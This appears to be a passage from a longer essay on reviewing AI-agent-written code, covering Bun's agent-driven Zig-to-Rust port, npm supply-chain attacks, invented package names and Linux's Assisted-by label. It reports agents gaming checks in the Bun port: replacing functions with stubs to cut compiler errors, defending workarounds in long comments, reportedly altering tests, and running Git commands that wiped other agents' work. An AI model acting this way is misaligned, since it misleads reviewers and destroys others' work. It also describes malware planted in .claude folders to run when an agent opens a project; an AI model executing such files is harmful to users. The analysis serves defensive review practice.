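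For most teams, TypeScript's route looks like the best model for features that help reviewers. Effect declarations, for example, could start as optional notes in an existing language, and the compiler would assume that any function without one could have any effect. But because effects spread to callers, early users would gain little until the common packages had declarations, much as early Python 3 users had to wait for libraries. Agents could write the missing declarations for thousands of packages, and a compiler could check each one against the package's code, so nobody would have to trust the agent or wait for the maintainer.

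A team taking this route should also keep the number of type-checking escape hatches, such as `any` and unchecked assertions, from growing. CI can count them across the codebase and reject any change that raises the total unless a named person approves it. In the past, teams often left the old ones in place because removing them was tedious and low-priority. An agent can remove them a few files at a time, though the reviewer should still check that the new types are right.

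## The rewrite of Bun from Zig to Rust by AI agents

In May 2026, AI agents translated more than half a million lines of Bun's code from Zig to Rust, a stricter language, in 11 days. Bun is a toolkit that runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, installs their packages and runs their tests. It gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, had built it in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C.

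Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from Bun's own account, which Sumner published in July 2026. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner. Anthropic also made the model that did the translation, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and its coding tool Claude Code runs on Bun. It therefore had good reason to want the rewrite to look successful. But Bun's code is public, so critics could check parts of the account, and Sumner describes several of the agents' mistakes in detail.

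### Why style rules had not stopped the memory bugs

The JavaScript engine has a garbage collector, which frees memory the program can no longer reach. Bun's Zig code had to free its own memory explicitly while also handling JavaScript values that the collector managed. In one bug, a program that used Bun to send data over the network could release the data after Bun had saved its memory address but before Bun sent it.

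In Zig, whoever uses a value usually has to arrange the cleanup:

```zig
const bytes = try pin(value);
defer bytes.unpin();      // runs at the end of this block
```

If the author forgets the second line, the program leaks memory. If an error path elsewhere also cleans up, the program may free the same memory twice and crash. A reviewer has to check for both mistakes at every use. In Rust, the author of a type writes the cleanup once, and the compiler inserts it wherever a value goes out of use.

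Bun's team had planned to deal with this through stricter style rules and special pointer types in Zig. Sumner objects that a style guide works only if somebody enforces it, and enforcement has mostly meant code review. The team already ran its tests with a memory-error detector on every commit, but the bugs continued.

Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), disagrees with this diagnosis in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. Kelley argues that teams eliminate bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, as the database company TigerBeetle does in Zig, and that Bun spent too little. Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that Bun's team constantly tested its Zig code with generated inputs, saying Bun's developers had told the Zig team they did no such testing.

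Kelley is probably right that more care would have removed many of the bugs. But that care takes reviewers' attention on every change, and agents were already submitting many of Bun's changes. In one of Sumner's examples, every call to Bun's build function leaked about 3 MB. The team had an earlier fix in Zig but didn't merge it, because it was harder to be confident in the fix without automatic cleanup. After 2,000 builds, the last Zig release used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but it's a rare case in which a language feature affected whether a team would approve a change.

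### From a porting guide to passing tests

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible, leaving improvements for later. The work began with about three hours of discussion with Claude. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide, 600 lines long according to Gergely, that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. One of its rules prohibited agents from using raw pointers just to silence the compiler's borrowing errors.

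Rust's compiler also needs information about how long each reference stays valid, which Zig code doesn't include. Agents therefore went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and proposed a lifetime for each difficult field. Two other agents tried to find errors in each proposal. The results went into a table for the translating agents to consult, and Sumner read over both documents.

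After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, some agents were running Git commands that set aside or erased every agent's uncommitted changes. Sumner banned those commands and assigned 16 agents to each of four copies of the code. At their peak, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Two AI reviewers read each change before the agents committed it. They saw only the diff, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of the bugs they caught involved a C library that Bun uses to close pipes, the channels through which programs exchange data. The library takes a moment to finish closing a pipe, but Rust's automatic cleanup freed the pipe's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The Rust compiler accepted this code because it can't check what a C library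 does with a pointer.

None of the translated code worked at first. Once the agents had sorted out circular dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the system shared out among the 64 agents. Some of them took the instruction to get everything compiling too literally and replaced troublesome functions with stubs. A stub of `lateFee` in Rust could look like this:

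```rust
fn late_fee(total_cents: u64, days_late: u64) -> u64 {
    todo!()
}
```

The compiler accepts this function, but calling it stops the program with an error. An agent could also have written `0` instead of `todo!()`, and the program would then run without crashing but charge customers no fee. Either way, the number of compiler errors falls just as it would after a real repair. The agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and reports that the problem stopped within a few hours.

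The next step was to run Bun's tests. Two days after the first run in CI, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the change.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Zig code, without comments | 535,496 lines |
| Lines added by the port | 1,009,272 |
| Time from start to merge | 11 days |
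| Model use at Anthropic's public prices | About $165,000 |
| Sumner's estimate for doing it by hand | Three engineers for about a year |
| Assertions (single checks within tests) run on Linux | 1,386,826 |
| Known regressions by July, all fixed | 19 |
| Bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version had fixed by July | 128 |
| Rust code in unsafe blocks in July | About 4% |

The 128 fixes address problems ranging from memory leaks to miscoloured help text. Some aren't evidence for Rust, because they came from work that the team could also have done in Zig. Kelley similarly points out that part of the reduction in the size of Bun's program file came from general tidying up.

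### Matching code that behaved differently

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but meant different things. This is a simplified version of one of them:

```zig
// Zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
```

```rust
// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a graph and check that it lands in the expected position. Bun uses this graph to update a web page while a developer edits it. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates the code inside the brackets. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, and release builds leave it out along with the code inside its brackets. Debug builds therefore worked properly, but the released program never added the file, which broke live updating for some projects that use the React library.

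A reviewer comparing the two versions side by side would see a faithful translation. Separating the action from the check fixes the problem:

```rust
let index = graph.insert_stale(file)?;
debug_assert!(index == expected);
```

In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code had used up to 2,048, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real number. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The placeholder got past the compiler, the AI reviewers and more than a million assertions. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake from the Zig code, which tried to write one item past the end of a list. Rust checks for this and stopped the program. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had left out that check, so the same mistake could have corrupted memory there.

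### A million lines that nobody read in full

Kelley's main criticism is that if the tests were too weak to catch the bugs in the Zig code, there is no reason to trust them to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Testing the port was easier, because it only had to behave like the old version, and the Rust compiler now rejects many of the memory errors that the tests used to miss. But Kelley's argument still holds for any fault that neither the compiler nor a test detects, such as the `debug_assert!` mistake.

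Sumner answers the charge that nobody reviewed the code by saying that two AI reviewers read every line. He checked that they were catching real discrepancies, and also read a lot of the Rust beside the original Zig. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends this procedure as proper engineering and praises the trial run and how Sumner corrected the process when agents misbehaved. That seems fair, but one person can't have read most of the result. At 300 lines an hour, someone reading day and night for all 11 days would read less than 8% of it.

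Reading a sample gives only limited assurance. If a reviewer spent 100 hours reading 30,000 randomly chosen lines and found no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about one fault per 10,000 lines (at 95% confidence), or about 100 faults in a million lines. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every fault in the sample, which the `debug_assert!` example makes doubtful.

Other critics objected that the agents had changed some of the old tests so that the Rust version would pass, as heise's *AI Porting* reported after the merge. Sumner wrote that the port skipped or deleted no tests, and reported checking by hand that they were really running, but this doesn't rule out altered tests. Some alterations would be legitimate. For example, one test expected Bun to give up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version needs less memory for each level and read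 the file successfully. Even so, a person should review every altered test, because a weakened test can hide a fault in any amount of code, and the list of altered tests would be far shorter than the port itself.

The third complaint concerns unsafe code. heise quotes the objection that Rust prevents memory bugs only if the code doesn't overuse `unsafe`. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen argues that the number of unsafe blocks suggests the rewrite didn't deliver the promised memory safety. Piirainen writes as a user who had moved all development work to Bun before becoming disillusioned.

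In July the code contained about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords. Sumner replies that 78% of the `unsafe` blocks are a single line, typically a pointer from C++ code or a call to a C library. He expects the share of unsafe code to fall as the team replaces Zig-style code with ordinary Rust. It will stay higher than in pure Rust projects because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries.

The 4% share is the same as Android's, but Android's developers wrap unsafe code in small safe interfaces. A literal translation from Zig won't do this by itself, so a reviewer has to read more of the code around each unsafe block. Still, a reviewer looking for memory bugs can now start from about 27,000 marked lines, which would take about 90 hours to read once. The Zig version had no such marks. Piirainen's conclusion is therefore too strong, although Bun is not fully memory-safe.

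### The record since the merge

Translation took 11 days, but the first stable release came 98 days after the merge. Piirainen lists several missed dates, starting with a promised release on 7 July. Checking did not account for all of the delay, because *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the release announcement of 20 August, also introduced many new features. But in July Sumner acknowledged that, although he had been confident enough to merge in May, he was not yet confident enough to release.

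Two days after the merge, Sumner added fixes for 36 security flaws that attackers could reach, according to the changelog *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026). Some may have been old bugs from the Zig code and others new mistakes in the port. By July the team had also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and was testing Bun's parsers around the clock with generated input, which had led to about 15 fixes.

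Anthropic meanwhile tried out the Rust port on its own customers, in versions of Claude Code from 17 June onwards. Willison confirmed that Claude Code was using the port by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed any other change. This is good evidence that the port wasn't badly broken, since Claude Code runs on millions of machines. But it is only one application and presumably uses only some of Bun's features.

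The number of issues fixed in later releases doesn't show how many bugs the translation caused. Bun 1.4 fixed over 2,900 issues, but that total goes back to version 1.3.0 and so includes fixes made in Zig. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) fixed 202 more in September, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) fixed 166 in October. These could be old bugs, translation errors or bugs in new features. A count of bugs that occur in 1.4 but not in the last Zig release would be much more useful, but Bun doesn't seem to have updated its count of 19 since July.

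Users report mixed but mostly manageable experiences. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) describes how Trigger.dev, a company that runs background jobs for programmers, moved its own code to Bun 1.4.4 and removed Node.js, Bun's main competitor, from the containers running it. *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), from the Japanese engineering blog エンジニアノート, lists four things that broke in the move from 1.3 to 1.4. The worst was a `read()` function that used to return everything waiting in a buffer and now returns one piece, so a program could silently process only part of its data. These look more like deliberate changes than translation mistakes, but users still had to find them. The migrated programs had few tests and were checked mostly by starting them and sending requests.

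In October a security flaw appeared in the decoder of Brotli, a widely used compression library. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026) reports that it affected Bun, Node.js and several Python packages, and that researchers had demonstrated an attack that ran their own code on one build of Node.js. Translating Bun's own code couldn't prevent the flaw, because it was in a library that Bun shares with other software. Bun 1.4.4, the latest version as of mid-November, includes a corrected decoder.

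Bun's developers now seem to require more than passing tests when they port something. Version 1.4.3 added a TypeScript type checker ported from Microsoft's Go version. It passed all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance checks, but the developers wrote in the release notes that for something so complex these "aren't enough". They therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 public projects and compared the two checkers' output. Every error had to match in file, line, column and code. In doing this they partly conceded Kelley's point about test suites, and the comparison is a better way to find differences that nobody thought to test.

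The rewrite didn't reduce the number of changes awaiting review. In August, Piirainen counted over 5,000 open pull requests. The month before, Bun's automated contributor made 15,800 commits, while Sumner made 790. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests now come from Claude prompting Claude. The compiler's checks are more valuable at that volume, since no team of Bun's size could read so many changes closely.

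### Translation was cheaper than trust

The translation cost $165,000, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Three engineers working for a year at $100 an hour would cost about $555,000, if they finished on time. Sumner adds that a rewrite by hand would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes, so the team would never have tried it. Gergely quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer, as calling the price an incredible deal.

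The $165,000 covers model use up to the merge. It leaves out Sumner's time, the later security reviews, the three months before release, and users' work to adapt. It also leaves out the test suite, which Bun's developers had built over several years.

Reading the whole port once, at 300 lines an hour, would have taken a person about 3,400 hours and cost roughly $336,000, twice as much as the translation. Bun avoided most of that cost by relying on the compiler, the tests, AI reviewers and early users. That seems reasonable for a developer tool whose users can go back to the old version. It would be much less reasonable for a medical device, where an undetected placeholder could injure somebody before anyone reported it.

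### What made Bun a favourable case

The most important advantage was that Bun's tests were in TypeScript. They run Bun much as a user would and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could be used to check both versions. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. If the tests had been in Zig and had called Bun's internal functions, the agents would have had to translate them too, and an agent that misunderstood a function could have repeated the mistake in that function's test.

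The tests also make Bun less dependent on any one language. Hashimoto, whom Willison (2026) quotes, concluded that Bun could probably move to any language within a week or two and that Rust was now expendable. But a language that rejects fewer mistakes would leave more for the tests and reviewers to find.

Gergely adds that the project had a motivated engineer who knew the codebase very well, and a token budget that it could spend with no guarantee of success. Zig and Rust are also similar enough for a fairly literal translation. A move from Python to Rust would require many more design decisions, and the reviewer couldn't simply compare files side by side.

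Paul Dix, a software founder whom Willison also quotes, thinks critics understate the achievement when they point out that the agents had an old version to compare against. Dix argues that AI can build highly complex software wherever people can build a system to verify it. He may well be right, but for most companies the verification system is the expensive part. Only a small minority of LeadDev's survey respondents even track the defects that reach production.

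### TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

Two American initiatives aim to do something similar for the C code that much of the world's software depends on. In 2024, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), which is meant to translate C automatically into Rust of the quality a skilled Rust programmer would write. As of 2025 it was still a research programme, with several teams developing translation tools.

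This goal is harder than Bun's. Sumner accepted Rust that looked like Zig and left much of the unsafe code for later. C also gives a translator less information than Zig does. A Zig slice, the usual way to pass a list, records the list's length, while a C pointer may refer to one item or many, and the translator has to work out which from the rest of the program. If it gets this wrong, the Rust version may crash on valid input or need unsafe code to avoid crashing.

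The Great Refactor is a 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It called for creating a research organisation, with a budget of about $100 million, to secure 100 million lines of critical open-source code by 2030, mainly by using AI to translate C into Rust.

Bun's figures suggest that the budget is plausible but tight:

| Item | Cost for 100 million lines |
|---|---|
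| Translation at 31 cents a line | $31 million |
| One human reading of the output, if it grows as Bun's did | $63 million |
| Left for tests, security review and work with maintainers | $6 million |

Model prices will probably fall, and part of the growth in Bun's code was comments, so the real costs could be lower. But each of the hundreds of libraries would need its own preparation, and many have far weaker tests than Bun. Volunteers maintain some of them and may not know Rust. If they refuse the new version, somebody else will have to maintain it, and every program that uses the old version will have to switch.

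C libraries do have the advantage that a Rust replacement can offer the same interface, so existing programs and tests can call either version. The interface needs some unsafe code, but it lets a team send the same inputs to both versions and compare the results, as Google did with 30 million GIF images. Such a programme could sensibly start by building these comparison tests for the most widely used libraries. They would take much less work than reading all the code, and maintainers could use them to check agents' changes to the C version even if nobody translated it.

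## Package registries and the dependencies that AI agents install

The Brotli flaw reached Bun through a library that Bun's developers didn't write. Every project that installs packages takes a similar risk, and agents now choose some of those packages. Agents usually install packages as they work, before anyone reviews the change. A malicious package can therefore steal passwords before the pull request exists, too early for review to prevent the theft.

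### What one added line installs

Suppose the agent that wrote `lateFee` runs `npm install tidy-dates`. The project's list of dependencies grows by one line:

```diff
  "dependencies": {
+   "tidy-dates": "^2.1.0"
  }
```

The installer does much more than that:

1. It looks up the name in the registry. Anyone can register an unused name, so a match shows only that somebody has published something under it.
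2. It picks a version, normally the latest, which here is 2.1.0. The `^` lets later installs take any newer version below 3.0.0.
3. It downloads the packages that `tidy-dates` needs, then the packages that those need, and so on. Programmers call the indirect ones transitive dependencies.
4. Until July 2026, npm then ran any install scripts, programs that finish setting up a package. They have the same access to the machine as the person or agent running the install.
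5. It writes the exact version and checksum of every package into a lock file, so that the next install gets the same files.

If `tidy-dates` depends on three packages and each of those depends on three more, the agent has added 13 packages. If each package has 1,000 lines, a reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need about 43 hours to read them all. The lock file lists all 13 packages but contains none of their code, and GitHub collapses the lock file's diff by default.

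AI agents rarely add new dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that 29.5% of 26,760 agent pull requests imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. Three quarters of those additions specified a version.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that agents chose dependency versions with known vulnerabilities 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people, and a patched version usually existed. Software can check versions without a human reviewer. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that looks up each dependency in the registry and blocks the agent from using an outdated version. When the agent first picked an outdated version, it ended up using the latest one in 39 of 42 runs with Claude Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek.

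### Names that models make up

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an agent tries to install one, npm returns an error and no harm is done, unless an attacker has already registered the name.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) measured how often 16 models from 2023 and early 2024 invented package names. Across 576,000 code samples, at least 5.2% of the package names from commercial models were invented, and 21.7% of those from open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. When the researchers repeated 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker can therefore find names to register by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

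Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach customers of several AI companies. DeepSeek's open-weight model was no worse than the others, but small, older open models still do badly. One with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of its package names in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026).

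When Churilov checked in November 2026, only 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered over about six months, at least one of them with malware. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

These models answered single questions, and an agent that can search the registry should do better. But suppose agents did no better. If 1.3% of pull requests add a dependency, 4% of those names are invented and 1% of the invented names are registered, the chance per pull request is

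0.013 × 0.04 × 0.01 ≈ 1 in 190,000.

A single team could mostly ignore that. At the same rate, the 110 million pull requests that agents opened on GitHub in September 2026 would include about 570 such cases, although many of the packages would be harmless. The estimate could be too low, because attackers would pick the names that models invent most often.

*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented package names while the model is writing. But Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking names against the registry's list doesn't help once an attacker has registered an invented name. Hijacked versions of real packages are probably the bigger danger, since thousands of projects already install those packages.

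### The npm worms and the new publishing rules

In mid-September 2025, self-copying malware called Shai-Hulud infected dozens of npm packages through compromised maintainer accounts, according to heise online's *After major npm attack*. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for credentials. If it found a token for publishing to npm, it released infected versions of that developer's own packages, which spread it to their users. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reports that GitHub's René-Corail believed the malware could have led to an endless stream of attacks if GitHub had not intervened.

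GitHub owns npm, but it can't read everything on it either. People publish over 30,000 npm packages a day, hundreds of them malicious. GitHub scans every version automatically and has a person confirm each detection before removing anything. The reforms have therefore concentrated on who can publish and what runs during installation. GitHub, the blogger Robert and Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, give these dates for the main changes:

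| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, stops running install scripts by default |
| September 2025 | GitHub announces stricter login rules, shorter-lived tokens and wider use of trusted publishing |
| April 2026 | pnpm starts waiting 24 hours by default before it installs a new version |
| May 2026 | npm offers staged publishing, in which a person approves each release |
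| June 2026 | npm locks important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address |
| July 2026 | npm 12 stops running install scripts by default; GitHub's automatic updater, Dependabot, starts waiting three days |
| About January 2027 | Tokens that skip two-factor login lose the power to publish directly |

SC Media's *GitHub to update npm authentication, publishing policies* reports that publishing tokens last seven days under GitHub's 2025 plan for npm. Trusted publishing removes the stored token. The maintainer tells npm which CI workflow may publish the package, and the workflow gets a short-lived identity token each time it runs. Help Net Security's *After Shai-Hulud, GitHub tightens npm publishing security* explains that this leaves fewer credentials for a thief to reuse.

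Maintainers do most of the extra work. *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reports that they backed the plan but worried about managing tokens and about how the plan would affect their automated releases.

### What a provenance attestation proves

Provenance attestations are signed records of how packages were built. npm introduced them in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

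Suppose the maintainer of `tidy-dates` releases version 2.2.0 with an attestation. A CI workflow fetches the source code, builds the package and calculates its checksum. A signing service confirms the workflow's identity and issues a certificate that names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. The workflow then signs a statement containing the checksum and the commit, and npm publishes it alongside the package. Anyone who downloads the package can check the signature and compare the checksum with that of their own copy.

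| Claim about `tidy-dates` 2.2.0 | Does the attestation prove it? |
|---|---|
| The named workflow produced this exact file | Yes |
| The workflow started from the recorded commit | Yes |
| The file contains only what is in that commit | No, because the workflow can change or add files |
| The maintainer wanted this release | No |
| Somebody other than the author read the code | No |
| The code is safe | No |

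Checking a package's provenance attestation helps against a thief who steals a token and uploads a package from another computer, because the upload will lack the project's usual attestation. It doesn't help if an attacker takes over the project itself. On 4 August 2026, attackers who controlled the account behind keyv, a popular data-storage package, put malware in its public repository and released it through the project's own workflow, so the malicious version had a valid attestation. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that provenance attests "build integrity, not source integrity".

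The same thing had happened in May, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Grafana Labs was one of the companies hit, according to *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

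The keyv attack spread much further. Likhith (2026) counted 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages published in under four hours in *ChainDrop npm Worm*. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reported over 1,300 versions in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026). Chainguard warns in *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* that nobody has published a complete, verified list.

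The malicious keyv release first ran its malware from an install script. npm 12 would have skipped that script by default, but it was only four weeks old at the time. The malware also planted files in projects' `.claude` and `.vscode` folders so that it would run again when a developer or an AI agent opened a copy of the project, and blocking install scripts doesn't prevent that.

A package's installed file may differ from the public source code that a reviewer reads. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from public information and compare the results with the published files. For npm packages without provenance, 51% of the rebuilds finished and 53% of those matched, ignoring harmless differences. The method therefore confirmed about 27% of these packages, compared with about 53% of those with provenance. Most of that gap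 comes from better practices at the projects that adopt provenance. When the researchers rebuilt the same npm packages with and without the recorded provenance information, the information added only 1.5 percentage points. A mismatch isn't usually a sign of an attack, since even a slightly different version of a build tool can change the resulting file.

Adoption is also patchy. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in the four registries that Solarin and colleagues studied have attestations. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found them on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. These figures are higher because the samples include only packages with regular releases. A team that required provenance for every package would have to give up many useful ones.

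### How much a day's wait helps

As a compromise, pnpm has since November 2025 let users block any release that has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro tested this policy on 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks with stolen credentials. It would have flagged 17, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence of their own. The policy also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of one genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

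Waiting before installing new releases worked better. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a one-week wait would have kept out 40. pnpm's evidence policy flags the five that a one-day wait misses, so using both would have stopped all 41, at least in hindsight. Users have to set the wait explicitly to make it strict, because pnpm's default accepts a newer release if no older one fits. npm has had a similar setting since February 2026, but it is off by default.

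Even if everybody waited, some malware would still be discovered, because npm and several security companies scan new releases without waiting for victims. Their scanners don't all catch the same malware. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that a known version of the Shai-Hulud worm got past npm's scanner in four releases that September, and the security company Aikido found them the same week.

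A better objection is that a week's wait doesn't protect against a malicious package that goes unnoticed for months. The 41 releases come from attacks that people noticed quickly. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a group that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes, so Dependabot exempts them from the wait. It also conflicts with the approach in *YUL*, which pushes agents towards the latest version and so makes them more likely to install a malicious release in its first few hours. A better rule for agents would be to install the newest version that has been public for a few days, unless a newer one fixes a listed vulnerability. An installer can enforce this rule without taking up a reviewer's time.

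### Approved lists and permissions for each package

npm 12 already includes a small approved list. A project has to name the packages whose install scripts may run, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes the command that adds them. Some packages really need their scripts. If npm skips the script for the image library sharp, for example, installation succeeds but the program may fail later when it tries to load the library. An agent that runs into this error can simply approve the script itself, much as it might write `any` to silence a type error. Teams should therefore require a person's approval for any change to the list. That person will need better information too. Gooding notes that npm shows the command a script runs, but not which files it reads or whether it uses the network. A contributor has proposed adding a report of this.

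A stricter policy would let agents install only packages on an approved list. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends such lists, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes shared collections of certified modules for AI-assembled software. Either would stop an agent from installing a package whose name it had invented. Either would also block a hijacked version of an approved package, but only if people approved exact versions. Many companies would have had keyv on their list, so a list of package names would have let the malicious version through.

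Approving exact versions is a lot of work. If a project uses 500 packages and each has four releases a year, someone has to review 2,000 releases, which takes 500 hours at 15 minutes each. A company can share reviews across its projects and skip updates it doesn't need, but people under that much pressure will probably start approving versions without reading them.

Permissions for each package would give reviewers less to read. A project might declare:

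```json
{
  "tidy-dates": { "clock": true, "network": false, "files": false }
}
```

If a new version of `tidy-dates` tried to contact a server, the running program would block it. An agent could change `false` to `true`, but a reviewer would see that in the diff and could ask why a date library needs the internet. This resembles an effect declaration, except that it works in existing languages. The open-source tool LavaMoat already does something similar for JavaScript. Node.js's built-in permission system is less useful here because it applies to the whole program, so a date library gets the same access as everything else.

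Permissions help most with packages that need few of them. The axios package, which attackers hijacked in March 2026, exists to send data over the network, so a network permission wouldn't have stopped malware inside it from sending data too. Permissions also don't help if a date library returns the wrong date. Install scripts would need their own limits. The keyv malware downloaded a copy of Bun and used it to run its main program, which a storage library has no reason to do. A good test would be to run the malicious releases from past attacks under such limits and count how many could still steal anything.

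### Having the agent write the function instead

`lateFee` uses only one function from `tidy-dates`. The agent could have written it:

```typescript
function parseDate(text: string): Date {
  const parts = /^(\d{4})-(\d\d)-(\d\d)$/.exec(text);
  if (!parts) throw new Error(`Not a date: ${text}`);
  return new Date(Date.UTC(+parts[1], +parts[2] - 1, +parts[3]));
}
```

A reviewer can read these five lines in a minute, and the project no longer depends on 13 packages from strangers. But the function accepts 31 February and turns it into 3 March, which a reviewer could easily miss. Like a newly ported library, it also has no earlier users who might have found the fault. If the company's other teams ask their agents for the same function, the company will end up with several slightly different versions, and fixing one won't fix the others. Vulnerability scanners look for known packages, so they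 won't recognise any of these versions.

For small, simple functions, having an agent write the code still seems better than installing a package. One reason so many tiny packages exist is that writing these functions by hand was tedious, and agents now do that work. The new code adds to the review load, but it is short enough for a person to read. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* proposes scoring agents partly on whether they avoid unnecessary dependencies, which would encourage them to write small functions themselves.

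The argument for replacing a package with agent-written code weakens quickly as the function grows. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer needs ten minutes to read 50 lines and ten hours to read 3,000, and few reviewers will stay attentive that long. An agent's own encryption code or image decoder is also a poor substitute for one that specialists have spent years trying to break. A team could let agents write replacements of up to about 50 lines, with tests for awkward inputs such as 31 February, and require a person to approve any new package before the agent installs it. Only about one agent pull request in 77 adds a dependency, so these approvals wouldn't interrupt people often.

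## Recording which code an AI wrote

A rule that applies only to agents, such as requiring approval before they install a package, depends on knowing which changes agents made. Signed build provenance doesn't show this, because it identifies the workflow that built a package, not the author of the code. Git stores an author's name with every commit, but that is often the name of the person who ran the agent.

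The simplest remedy is to ask contributors. Linux kernel developers tried this in 2026 and agreed to drop the required label within months.

### The kernel's Assisted-by label

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a meeting of the kernel's maintainers in late 2025. They agreed that a person must answer for every patch (a proposed change), that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Under the rules released with Linux 7.0, a commit message might look like this:

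```
usb: free the buffer when a transfer fails

The error path returned early and leaked the buffer.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5.5 sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz
```

The `Assisted-by` line names the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, here a checker called sparse. A contributor adds `Signed-off-by` to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding `Signed-off-by`. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

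By July some maintainers wanted to change or drop the label. Brauner (2026) complained on the kernel's mailing list that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies, and suggested a plain `Assisted-by: LLM` (for large language model). The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the label, saying that contributors followed the rule unevenly and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, objected. In a message that Koolstra (2026) quotes, he said he didn't care which model people named, but wanted to know when AI was involved so that he could review the patch accordingly.

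Other developers wanted to know what the AI had done. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to a patch from Corbet (2026), showed that an agent can easily learn to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. A second message from Brauner quotes a suggestion for free-text notes, ranging from "translate commit message" to an admission that the AI did everything and the submitter understands none of it. Such notes would help a reviewer much more than a model's name would, at least if people filled them in honestly.

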